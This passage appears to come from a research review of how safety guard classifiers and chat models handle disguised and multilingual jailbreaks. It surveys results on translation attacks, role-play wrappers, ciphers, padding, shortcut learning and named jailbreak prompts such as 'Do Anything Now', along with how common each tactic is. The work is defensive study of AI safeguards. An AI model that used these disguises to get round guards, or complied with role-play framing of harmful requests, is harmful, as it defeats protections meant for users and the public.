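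In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small guard on 13 languages and tested it on 11 others. They built it on XLM-R, a model already trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. To choose the training languages, they translated MultiJail into all 100, averaged XLM-R's internal representations of the text in each language, and sorted the languages into eight clusters. They then fine-tuned the guard on machine translations of an English safety dataset into one or two languages with plenty of data from each cluster.

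The training languages were English, Spanish, German, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. Bansal and Mishra call all of them high-resource, though other researchers class Swahili as low-resource. The table gives the larger version's average F1 over six test sets and its F1 on StrongREJECT, a list of forbidden requests. The last column gives the recall implied by the StrongREJECT F1, assuming the researchers added no harmless prompts to that list.

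| Language | Average F1 | StrongREJECT F1 | Implied recall on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 86.3 | 96.4 | 93% |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 98.1 | 96% |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 96.5 | 93% |
| Galician | 86.1 | 97.2 | 95% |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 96.0 | 92% |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 96.7 | 94% |
| Thai | 84.7 | 95.7 | 92% |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 94.3 | 89% |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 95.3 | 91% |
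| Hausa | 83.9 | 91.3 | 84% |
| Pashto | 83.7 | 93.7 | 88% |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 92.3 | 86% |

Transfer worked very well on these tests, with the average over the 11 unseen languages less than two points below English. The training language mattered less than one might expect from the cluster method. A version trained only on Chinese averaged 82.7 on Indic languages, compared with 86.3 for one trained only on Hindi. Most of the ability to generalise seems to come from XLM-R's earlier training.

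On JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless requests, the guard scored 78.1 in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai. Flagging every prompt would score 66.7 if the test had equal numbers of each. The guard flagged most of the harmful StrongREJECT requests in Thai, so its low Thai score on JailbreakBench probably came from also flagging many harmless requests.

Bansal and Mishra used machine translation to produce the non-English versions of these six test sets, as they did for the training data. The larger guard scored only 56.8 on a culturally specific, naturally collected set, far below its scores on translated prompts. CREST therefore gives good evidence that a guard can recognise translated English harms in languages it never trained on, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise harmful prompts that speakers of those languages write themselves.

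*One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) reports similar success with a detector that looks for jailbreak intent. Its average F1 was 97.1% on unseen languages, compared with 98.5% overall.

### What chat models do

Concern about low-resource languages began with chat models. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful English prompts into low-resource languages raised the rate at which they got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The rate for high-resource languages stayed below 15%, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

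Deng and colleagues followed with MultiJail, which consists of 315 harmful English prompts and native speakers' translations into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, 2026). They tested chat models on the prompts alone and together with an English jailbreak instruction. In both cases, the models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to *Minionese* (2026).

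*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 13 more recent models, with 81,900 prompt-response pairs. Replies were unsafe 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% of the time in high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). Eight of the 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, were about as safe or safer in the low-resource languages. The gap persisted in Mistral Large 3 (8.8 percentage points) and in two small models, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B (9.4 points) and Llama 3.1 8B (17.4 points).

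Lee and colleagues report that the overall difference of 2.3 points is not significant (p = 0.24). This is probably a mistake, because a chi-squared test on the roughly 57,000 replies in the two groups would give a p-value far below 0.001. They also write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a gap within one point, although their figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. Even so, 2.3 points is much smaller than the original threefold difference. The August 2026 review still describes greater vulnerability in low-resource languages as a consistent finding, which fits the smaller models better than the frontier ones.

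Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested chat models' own refusals rather than separate guards. They ran MultiJail on 61 configurations, made up of 16 models at different sampling settings, and collected 1.9 million replies, ten for each prompt. English was the most vulnerable language in 22 configurations, including all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude, so the 22 represent only a handful of models. For Grok, the attack success rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

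Grok looked safer in Bengali mostly for reasons other than failing to understand the requests, as the small models in Maddula's experiments failed to understand Base64. Only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed incomprehension, and English remained 6 to 9 points worse than every low-resource language after the researchers corrected for it. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second test set, though partly in different models.

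Lee and colleagues' main experiment suggests that some disguises, such as role-play or fiction, lose their effect in translation. They tested 1,235 jailbreak prompts, many of them disguised this way, in English and Korean, and scored how harmful the replies were from 0 to 100. Replies in Korean scored about 10 points lower. When they removed the disguises and asked directly, the average difference almost vanished, but five open models complied about 6 points more often in Korean than in English. The red-teamers had refined their prompts against models in English, and a carefully worded persona may not work as well once translated. Korean has plenty of training text, so these results are weak evidence about languages that have much less, such as Javanese.

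Llama Guard's misses in the Bengali test by Wang and colleagues showed that a guard can fail even when the chat model behind it is safer.

### Thin training data

A guard's training may lack ordinary text in a language, which its base model needs in order to learn to read that language, or labelled examples of harmful requests in it. CREST's results suggest that labelled examples in the language matter less. A guard trained on Assamese averaged 84.7 in Assamese, and one trained only on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained guard did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi.

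A shortage of ordinary text fits the results from Africa better than a shortage of labelled examples does. Error rates were lowest in Swahili, the best-resourced of the ten languages, and high in Ewe, Luganda and Nyanja. Abdullahi and colleagues note that none of the guards had trained on African-language examples of policies and conversations, so a lack of labelled examples can't explain the differences between the languages.

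*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained a probe, like the one described in the previous section, to separate harmful from harmless English prompts inside a chat model, then applied it to other languages. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the probe's AUC in Amharic was 0.977. When they only looked harmful, it fell to 0.561, close to chance. The same change lowered the AUC from 0.991 to 0.786 in Swahili, and only from 1.000 to 0.993 in French. In low-resource languages, the model apparently represents that a prompt concerns a dangerous subject but loses the distinction between asking for harm and mentioning it. A guard with the same weakness would have good recall but many false positives, as CultureGuard did in African languages.

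Developers now advertise guards that support up to 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that the guards' multilingual data relies substantially on machine translation of English safety data. Such data may teach a guard what English harms look like in Yoruba but omit harms that Yoruba speakers would recognise.

### Mistranslated test items

Native speakers translated MultiJail's prompts, but Zhang, Patel and colleagues had other native speakers rate all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in 66 more, for a total of 11%. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A guard that allows that prompt is right, but it is scored as having missed a harmful one.

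To measure how much this matters, Zhang, Patel and colleagues modelled the probability that chat model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ as

$$P = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first bracket is the model's general safety $\theta_j$, adjusted for the language by $\delta_{jL}$. The second adds the difficulty of the prompt in English ($\beta_i$), the general difficulty of the language ($\gamma_L$), and whatever is left over for that prompt in that language ($\tau_{iL}$). The weight $\alpha_i$ reflects how well the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones.

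Mistranslation should affect $\tau_{iL}$, but translation quality explained only about 1% of its variation. Badly translated prompts were still overrepresented among the extreme values, which included six severe translation errors. So mistranslation explains some of the outliers but little of the general pattern, at least in chat models. The native speakers did not rate Swahili or Javanese translations, where errors are probably more common.

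Machine translation can do far worse. Abdullahi and colleagues scored their translations automatically. Translated conversations averaged over 90% in all ten languages, but policies in Igbo averaged only 43%, so they kept 98 of 388 Igbo items. They dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, after its conversations scored 0.4%. Ewe's translations scored above 95%, which suggests that bad translation didn't cause the high error rate in Ewe. But the score comes from a GPT model that may handle Ewe poorly, and no native speaker checked it.

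In MultiJail, badly translated prompts tended to make chat models look less safe. Li and colleagues' first Chinese test also understated the performance of most judges, because the model used for translation had refused to translate many of the requests.

### Cultural mismatch and tokenization

An accurately translated prompt can still refer to things unfamiliar to speakers of the target language. Native speakers examined 30 MultiJail prompts with top translation ratings and extreme values of $\tau_{iL}$, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned American institutions such as the FBI, and five seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than the original. The sample is small and drawn from outliers, and Zhang, Patel and colleagues treat cultural mismatch only as a plausible contributor.

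Changing the cultural setting of prompts has had mixed effects on chat models. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), adapting prompts to local culture raised the attack success rate against Apertus-8B in every language shown, but lowered it in most languages for the other models. When Lee and colleagues replaced American institutions with Korean ones, harm scores fell by about 4 points on average.

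For guards, the evidence is mostly indirect. CREST's low score on the culturally specific set could reflect cultural mismatch, or the prompts could be harder in other ways. Abdullahi and colleagues report higher error rates in politics and in culture and religion than in health and education, but these rates, all from the English test, range only from 5.3% to 6.5%.

Tokenization splits a model's input into words or pieces of words. When a vocabulary covers a language poorly, the language's words break into many short fragments that are harder to interpret. Bansal and Mishra give this as the reason their guard performed less reliably in Icelandic, which has complex word forms, than in other languages in Latin script. They also argue that languages in Latin script do better because they share more of the vocabulary, but the larger guard averages 84.9 on the six unseen languages usually written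 in Latin script and 84.6 on the other five. Its Icelandic score is only about two points below its average for the unseen languages. Testing the tokenization explanation would require comparing miss rates with the number of fragments per word, or retraining the same guard with a different vocabulary.

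## Explanations for the misses and the experiments that test them

Four testable hypotheses may explain why guards catch direct requests but miss disguised ones. More than one could be right, since a guard might miss a cipher for one reason and a story for another.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization: the training data lacked this kind of disguise | Training on disguised examples raises recall on disguised prompts, and training on more direct requests does little |
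| Surface cues: the guard learned words that accompanied the "unsafe" label | Recall falls when the wording changes, and the guard flags harmless prompts that contain the same words |
| Dilution: harmless text around the payload weakens the signal of harm | Recall falls as the surrounding text gets longer |
| Recognition without action: the guard represents the harm, but this has too little influence on the verdict | Harmful and harmless versions remain distinct inside the guard even when it returns "safe" |

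Several of the best experiments studied chat models, so their results may not apply to guards.

### Missing training examples

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes mismatched generalization in chat models, where a model's abilities cover a kind of input that its safety training did not. A chat model learns to follow stories and read Base64 from a huge amount of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. Guards can have the same problem because developers often make them by fine-tuning a general language model on labelled prompts. If nearly all the "unsafe" examples are direct requests, the guard may not learn to flag disguised requests that the underlying model can understand.

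This explanation applies only if the underlying model can understand the disguised prompt. It therefore doesn't cover most of the ciphers that Zhang and colleagues tested, which the related chat models couldn't decode.

The clearest test used chat models. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with replies that covers harmful and harmless requests, both direct and disguised. To make the disguised prompts, the researchers extracted jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and had language models apply two to seven of them to each direct prompt. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus 50,000 safety examples of each of the four types, then repeated the training with some types left out.

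| Safety data added | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests | Harmful answers, human-written templates | Refusals, harmless disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Disguised harmful prompts only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
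| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

The direct requests in this test come from HarmBench, and the human-written templates come from a separate collection of jailbreaks. The disguised prompts are new, but the researchers made them in the same way as the training data.

Training on direct prompts almost eliminated harmful answers to direct requests but only reduced harmful answers to disguised ones from 71.0% to 57.5%, as mismatched generalization predicts. Training on disguised prompts carried over to direct requests much better, cutting harmful answers from 59.1% to 20.8%. A model can learn to handle disguised prompts, since the one trained on all four types almost never gave harmful answers to them and refused only 1.6% of the harmless ones.

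In the template column, even the model trained on all four types gave harmful answers to 14.0% of the human-written templates, compared with 1.7% of the prompts made in the same way as its training data. Some of the templates presumably use tactics missing from the training data, though their requests may also be different.

### What disguised training data did for guards

*WildGuard* reports the closest equivalent experiment on a guard. About 40,000 of the 86,759 items in the guard's training set are synthetic disguised prompts, with or without a reply, and half of those prompts are harmless. The researchers made the prompts with the same method as the WildJailbreak prompts, then retrained the guard without this data. The table gives F1 scores on their human-labelled test set.

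| Guard | Direct prompts (F1) | Disguised prompts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.5 | 32.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4 | 93.4 | 81.6 |
| WildGuard without synthetic disguised data | – | 77.1 |
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 |

Leaving out the disguised data lowered the guard's F1 on disguised prompts by 8.4 points, from 85.5 to 77.1. These scores imply that the guard caught at least 75% of the harmful disguised prompts with that data and at least 63% without it.

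WildGuard beat Llama Guard 2 by 39.4 points on disguised prompts, but its synthetic disguised data explains only about a fifth of that gap. The rest could come from the different base model, or from WildGuard's training labels matching the test labels more closely. The version retrained without the synthetic disguised data may still have been trained on a few disguised prompts, because its data included prompts from real chats and from people trying to provoke bad answers.

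A small amount of training data in the right style can matter a lot. Removing the 1,888 prompts from real chats, about 2% of the training items, lowered the guard's F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test set of real user prompts.

F1 doesn't show what happened to false positives. To measure these, the researchers put several guards around a chat model that was easy to jailbreak and tested them on 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless disguised prompts from WildJailbreak. Each guard checked both prompts and replies.

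| Guard | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |

WildGuard's 0.4% is one prompt out of 250. Aegis-Guard also blocked most of the harmful answers, but partly because it refuses prompts readily, including one in six of the harmless ones.

These results are from 2024. In 2026, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* introduced ARBITER, a guard that writes a short argument that the prompt is safe, another that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two before each verdict. The version trained on WildGuard's data caught 96% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak and flagged 7.62% of the harmless ones. AprielGuard caught about as many harmful prompts but flagged 31% of the harmless ones. These rates imply only about 210 harmless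 prompts, of which ARBITER flagged roughly 16 and AprielGuard roughly 65.

The gap between plain and disguised prompts nearly disappeared for ARBITER, a guard trained on both. The plain prompts came from XSTest, which mixes direct harmful requests with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. ARBITER caught 97.0% of the harmful requests and flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts.

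The written arguments probably contribute little to ARBITER's performance. A version trained on the same data without them had an F1 of 87.95 on WildGuard's test set, compared with 88.87 for ARBITER, and took about a tenth as long per prompt (0.067 seconds against 0.664).

### How new were the test prompts?

The ARBITER paper describes WildJailbreak and XSTest as out-of-domain tests, but neither is entirely new to a guard trained on WildGuard's data. WildJailbreak's disguised prompts come from the same generator as those in the training data, and many of the harmless direct prompts in that data are based on XSTest's categories. A guard that had learned the style of its training prompts would do well on both tests, even if it had no general ability to recognize disguised harmful requests.

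In a harder test, the researchers trained ARBITER separately on three datasets and ran each version on WildGuard's test set, which mixes direct and disguised prompts.

| ARBITER's training data | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's | 13.66% | 6.18% |
| AEGIS 2.0, from NVIDIA | 15.52% | 12.26% |
| ToxicChat | 36.34% | 6.69% |

When the guard was trained on AEGIS 2.0, it missed hardly any more of the harmful prompts but flagged twice as many harmless ones. Training it on ToxicChat made it miss far more of the harmful prompts. All three datasets contain some jailbreaks, so the comparison can't show what a guard learns from direct requests alone.

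Mismatched generalization is only informative as an explanation when it predicts misses in advance. After any miss, anyone can say that the disguise must have been outside the training data, and developers such as Meta haven't released the data needed to check this. The explanation does fairly well by that standard for WildGuard, whose developers did publish their training data. Because that data is in English, one would have expected trouble with Bengali, at least, and WildGuard did miss most of the Bengali prompts in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

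### Words that go with the label

The row for disguised harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak experiment shows a different failure. A model trained on disguised harmful prompts, without any harmless ones in disguise, refused 54.8% of harmless disguised prompts. It had apparently learned to refuse the disguise itself. It was also worse on the human-written templates, answering 44.3% of them harmfully, compared with 16.0% for the model that had also seen harmless disguised prompts. One likely reason is that the harmless examples forced the model to pay attention to the request, which helped with unfamiliar disguises too. (The model also had twice as much disguised data, which may have helped.)

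In shortcut learning, a model learns a cue that happens to go with the label. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) report in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that guards often rely too heavily on keywords that accompanied the labels in their training data, instead of on a prompt's meaning or intent. The guards performed significantly worse when the distribution of keywords changed. A disguise that paraphrases the request can also lower their performance this way, because it removes the alarming words without changing the request.

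Tasawong and colleagues found that removing the shortcut was not enough and that a guard must also learn the features developers want it to use. A guard that stopped relying on the word "bomb", for example, would need another way to recognize a request for a bomb.

Research on defences against prompt injection indicates how large such effects can be. These defences fine-tune a chat model to ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in its input. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding a single word or symbol common in attack data could increase false refusals by up to 50%. Moving a harmless task to the end of a prompt raised the rejection rate from below 10% to as high as 90%. These are the largest effects reported, so the typical effect is smaller.

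*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports a similar problem in AI agents trained to resist prompt injection. The agents missed 73–86% of the attacks that avoided the learned cues, and refused 25–71% of harmless content. Neither paper tested guards that judge harm, but developers also build most guards by fine-tuning on labelled attacks, so guards probably have this problem too.

The main evidence against the keyword explanation comes from XSTest, which tests whether alarming words alone can trigger a false positive. ARBITER's rates imply that XSTest has 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 had 80.0% recall and 95.2% precision on these prompts, which works out to about 8 false positives, or 3% of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4's figures imply about 17, or 7%. Guards that reacted mainly to words like "kill" would have flagged many more harmless prompts.

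However, guards could still depend on words by treating a dangerous topic as evidence of a dangerous request. Llama Guard 3 flagged 23 of the 100 harmless JailbreakBench requests, which share their topics with harmful ones, so it may do this even if it has learned that killing a computer process is harmless. XSTest has also been public for years, so developers could have trained on similar prompts, as WildGuard's developers did.

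### Cues in the reply

Guards that check replies may also have shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes a refusal-cue shortcut. Judging by the title, the concern is that a guard will treat the wording of a refusal as evidence that the reply is safe. This matters for disguised prompts because a chat model may add warnings to a harmful answer.

Results in *WildGuard* suggest that refusal wording is an easy cue for classifiers to rely on. A simple list of refusal phrases scored an F1 of 66.3 at telling refusals from other replies, and another group's classifier, trained specifically for this task, scored only 70.1. When the WildGuard researchers read through the errors of an early version of their own guard, they found that it often mislabelled replies that complied with a request but included caveats or warnings. They generated extra examples of these and other difficult replies,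 and the finished guard scored 88.6. The test measured whether classifiers could recognise refusals, not harmful replies, so it only shows that the cue is misleading.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards in Southeast Asian languages, found that guards were more likely to label a reply harmful when the prompt was harmful, whatever the reply said. Harmless prompts had little effect. If a disguise makes the prompt look harmless, a guard checking the reply would lose this bias and have to rely on the reply alone.

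### Long stories

Zaratiana and colleagues found several elaborate stories among GLiGuard's misses and suggested that a long story dilutes the signal of harm. But when Li and colleagues padded harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text, a judge missed at most 5% of the requests it had flagged before the padding.

The padding result rules out the simplest version of dilution, in which a guard averages the evidence of harm over all the tokens. The harmful JailbreakBench requests average 86 characters, or roughly 20 tokens, so a request would be about 2% of the text with 1,000 tokens of padding and about 0.1% with 16,000. A guard that averaged over the whole text would have missed almost every harmful request at the longer lengths.

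A few differences between the cases could explain why GLiGuard still missed long stories:

- **The guard.** GLiGuard is much smaller than the language models that Li and colleagues tested, and small guards may be worse at finding a short request in a long text.
- **The request.** The padded requests were clear-cut, and the padding left their wording unchanged. A request in a novel is often vaguer.
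- **The surrounding text.** Padding is irrelevant to the request, while a story gives a reason for making it. The story could then change the verdict through its content instead of its length.

The clarity of the request could matter a lot even if the story has the same small effect on every prompt's score. Suppose a guard's "unsafe" score is 4 points higher than its "safe" score for a blatant request. The formula for a guard with two labels then gives a 98% probability of "unsafe". If a story lowers the gap by 1.5 points, the probability falls to 92%, and the guard still flags the prompt. For a vague request with a gap of 1 point, the same story would lower the probability from 73% to 38%, and the guard would miss it.

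Existing results can't separate these possibilities. An experiment could put the same request in filler text and in a story of equal length, word it plainly and vaguely in each, and run all four versions on small and large guards. If dilution depends only on length, the filler and the story should cause about the same number of misses. The story would probably cause more, because layered fiction lowered Llama Guard's recall in the tests by Xin and colleagues.

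### Recognising harm without acting on it

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied chat models using four role-play wrappers, which set the same harmful request in an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence task, a red-team exercise or a historical case study, and left it in plain view. They also wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful prompt, with the same topic and form, to compare what happened inside the model.

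Across 520 requests, the red-team wrapper raised Llama-3.1-70B's share of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%, and its refusal rate fell from 95.0% to 64.8%.

To measure the signal of harm, they averaged the model's internal activity over the tokens of the request, once for harmful requests and once for their harmless counterparts, and took the difference. Let $r$ be that difference for plain prompts and $\delta$ the difference for the same requests in role-play. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

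$$\rho = \frac{\delta\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^{2}}.$$

A score near 1 means the signal is as strong in role-play as in plain prompts, and a score near 0 means little of it remains in the original direction. A second calculation of the score uses the last tokens the model processes before it begins to write its answer.

| Llama-3.1-70B's reaction to the role-play | Signal at the request | Signal at the start of the answer |
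|---|---|---|
| Changed from a refusal to a harmful answer | 0.741 | 0.067 |
| Still refused | 0.784 | 0.174 |

The model kept most of the signal separating harmful from harmless at the request, but very little of it reached the start of the answer. Three smaller models showed the same pattern. But the signal at the start of the answer was also weak for requests that the 70B model still refused, so a weak signal doesn't by itself produce a harmful answer.

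When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back to the smaller models' activity at the start of the answer, the models refused again, every time with the best settings. When they removed it from plain prompts, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of the requests. They chose these settings on the same requests they used to measure the effect, so both figures probably overstate it.

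Another edit, which reversed the scenario's average effect, also worked on new requests, but it raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The activity this edit changed therefore seems closer to a general tendency to refuse than to a judgement about harm.

### Which parts of the role-play mattered

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions, then tested all eight combinations. On average across four models, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful answers by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised them by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to the other two raised them by only 12.4 points.

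The experiment shows that an effect attributed to a persona can come mostly from the text around it. It doesn't test persona framing, because its personas were professional roles, not characters without rules.

In the main comparison between plain and role-play prompts, the plain prompts for the Llama and Qwen models included a short system message, which sets the assistant's general behaviour, and the role-play prompts did not. Removing that message could explain some of the change. But Gemma, which doesn't accept system messages, still showed the pattern, and the test of combinations kept the system message the same throughout.

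### Would the same thing happen in a guard?

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are fine-tuned from general language models and write their verdicts as text after the whole prompt, just as a chat model starts its answer. A harm signal that is strong at the request could fade before the verdict in the same way as in a chat model. Jiao and Anderson saw a signal weaken towards the last layer in guards for agents, and the tests on encoded text gave some evidence of enforcement failure, mostly in Llama Guard 3.

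Role-play probably works on a chat model partly because the model's training rewards following instructions, and the role-play wrapper supplies instructions to follow. A guard receives the wrapper as text to classify, and its training doesn't reward following those instructions. When Li and colleagues attributed requests to a character in a novel, at most 6% got past the judges.

Guards don't always keep classifying a prompt separate from obeying it. One of the guards in Young's test took on the persona that the prompt described, and a guard that does this could fail for the same reason as a chat model. Reasoning before the answer may not help much either. Qwen3-14B answered 91.1% of the role-play prompts harmfully with its reasoning mode on and 97.4% with it off.

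Researchers could easily apply the method to a guard such as Llama Guard 3 by giving it the same matched requests in the same wrappers and measuring the signal at the request and at the position of the verdict. If the signal is strong at the request but weak at the verdict, and restoring it changes "safe" to "unsafe" without causing many false positives, the explanation applies to guards too. If the wrappers rarely fool the guard, there are too few misses to explain.

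### Detectors and unfamiliar attacks

If all jailbreak disguises worked through the same internal mechanism, a detector trained on a few of them should catch the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, 2025) tested this in five open chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, recorded which prompts produced harmful answers, and trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt.

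When the test prompts came from attacks in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% of the time for the other two. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on the ten most successful attacks, leaving out one at a time. On the left-out attack, mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was the Mistral model, which had little safety training and was the easiest to jailbreak.

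They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. This fits mismatched generalization, since a detector trained on one attack would learn little about the others. But the test has less data than its 10,800 attempts suggest. On Llama-3.2-3B, even the most successful attack worked on only 14% of prompts, or about 42 of 300. The held-out results for that model therefore depend on at most a few dozen successful prompts per attack.

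The probes also had a different task from a guard's. They predicted whether an attack would work, on data where every request was harmful, whereas a guard has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Results from Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that role-play weakens this distinction less than it weakens the tendency to refuse. A guard might therefore generalise to new attacks better than these probes did, as long as it can read the request.

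The evidence on that is mixed. Fomin's classifiers had to separate attacks from harmless prompts, but still did worse on datasets they hadn't trained on. The model trained on all of WildJailbreak resisted most of the human-written templates, but failed on them about eight times as often as on prompts from its own generator.

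## How common each disguise is among real attempts

A guard that misses nearly every enciphered prompt can still catch most jailbreaks if hardly anyone uses ciphers. To estimate how many attempts a guard misses, a developer needs to know how common each disguise is and the guard's recall on it.

Researchers have counted jailbreak tactics in prompts shared online, in chat logs, and in contests and user studies where participants try to jailbreak a model. The unit they count varies by source. A collection of shared prompts lists each text once, however many people use it, while a chat log records every use. Researchers count conversations in contests and often count people in user studies. Most of these sources probably undercount encoded prompts.

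### Prompts that people share

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat in early 2023 and sorted them by hand into types that could overlap. They classed 76 (97.44%) as "pretending", which changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the request. Fourteen prompts claimed a special mode or privilege, and five turned the request into another task, such as continuing a text.

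"Pretending" is broader than persona framing because it also covers research pretexts. Liu and colleagues don't state how many prompts used each narrower pattern, but the counts can be calculated from the number of test runs. They ran each prompt 25 times per topic and list 1,750 runs per topic for character role-play, which makes 70 prompts, or 90%. By the same calculation, two prompts used a research pretext and one relied on translation.

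For *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gathered 448 prompts from a wider set of sites and forums and put each in a single category.

| Category | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating another AI model, such as one with no restrictions | 218 | 48.7% |
| Playing a character or acting out an imagined scenario | 141 | 31.5% |
| Answering in a set form, such as a program or another language | 42 | 9.4% |
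| Several strategies at once | 37 | 8.3% |
| Innocent pretext, such as research or a joke | 10 | 2.2% |

The first two categories cover most persona framing and nested fiction, and together they make up 80% of the prompts. The figure would be 88% if every mixed prompt also used a persona or a story. Encodings are almost absent because Yu and colleagues studied only prompts that read smoothly and make sense as ordinary text. The "another language" prompts mostly set the language of the answer, which the attacker can then translate.

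*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has the largest of the three collections, with 1,405 jailbreak prompts found among 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. That 9.3% does not measure how common jailbreaks are in chat traffic, because several of the 14 sources exist specifically to share jailbreaks.

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreak prompts by similar wording and described the 11 largest groups. These include the "Do Anything Now" persona and its variants, a group with two characters who always disagree, and a group that sets up a fictional world. None seems to depend on a cipher or a low-resource language. The paper doesn't give the share of prompts that use each strategy, but most of the jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story.

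Personas and fiction are the most common disguises in all three studies, but the studies aren't independent. All three drew on Jailbreak Chat, and the two larger ones also share several other sources.

Collections probably also overstate personas because people copy and modify these long prompts, and each version can count as a new prompt. Yu and colleagues deliberately kept every version of "Do Anything Now". Encoding a request takes only a converter, so there is little to post. Some users also keep their prompts private. Shen and colleagues saw people on Discord asking others not to repost prompts in public, and one group of prompts took 142 days to spread from there to Reddit.

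### Chat logs

Logs should be better evidence because they include people who never post anything. For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. They collected about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024, and counted how often the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts appeared.

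| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 |

Judging by their names, most of these are personas. Narotica has the most uses, but "Do Anything Now" has two and a half times as many users.

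At most 1,297 users, or 0.6% of the IP addresses, used the seven prompts, for a total of 9,845 uses. Two toxicity classifiers together flagged 10.46% of user messages, or roughly 276,000. Even if every use of the seven prompts were flagged, they would make up only 3.6% of the flagged messages. The other flagged messages could be direct requests, less famous disguises, or further messages in conversations where a jailbreak had already worked.

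Many of the flagged messages may not have been attempts to get dangerous help. OpenAI's moderation service, one of the two classifiers, put 88.5% of the messages it flagged in its sexual category. A free chat service that requires no account probably attracts more people looking for restricted content than a typical one does, which could explain why so many of the popular prompts have erotic names.

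Counting named prompts works only for text that people copy. Each encoded request is a different string of characters, so this method would miss encodings even if they were common.

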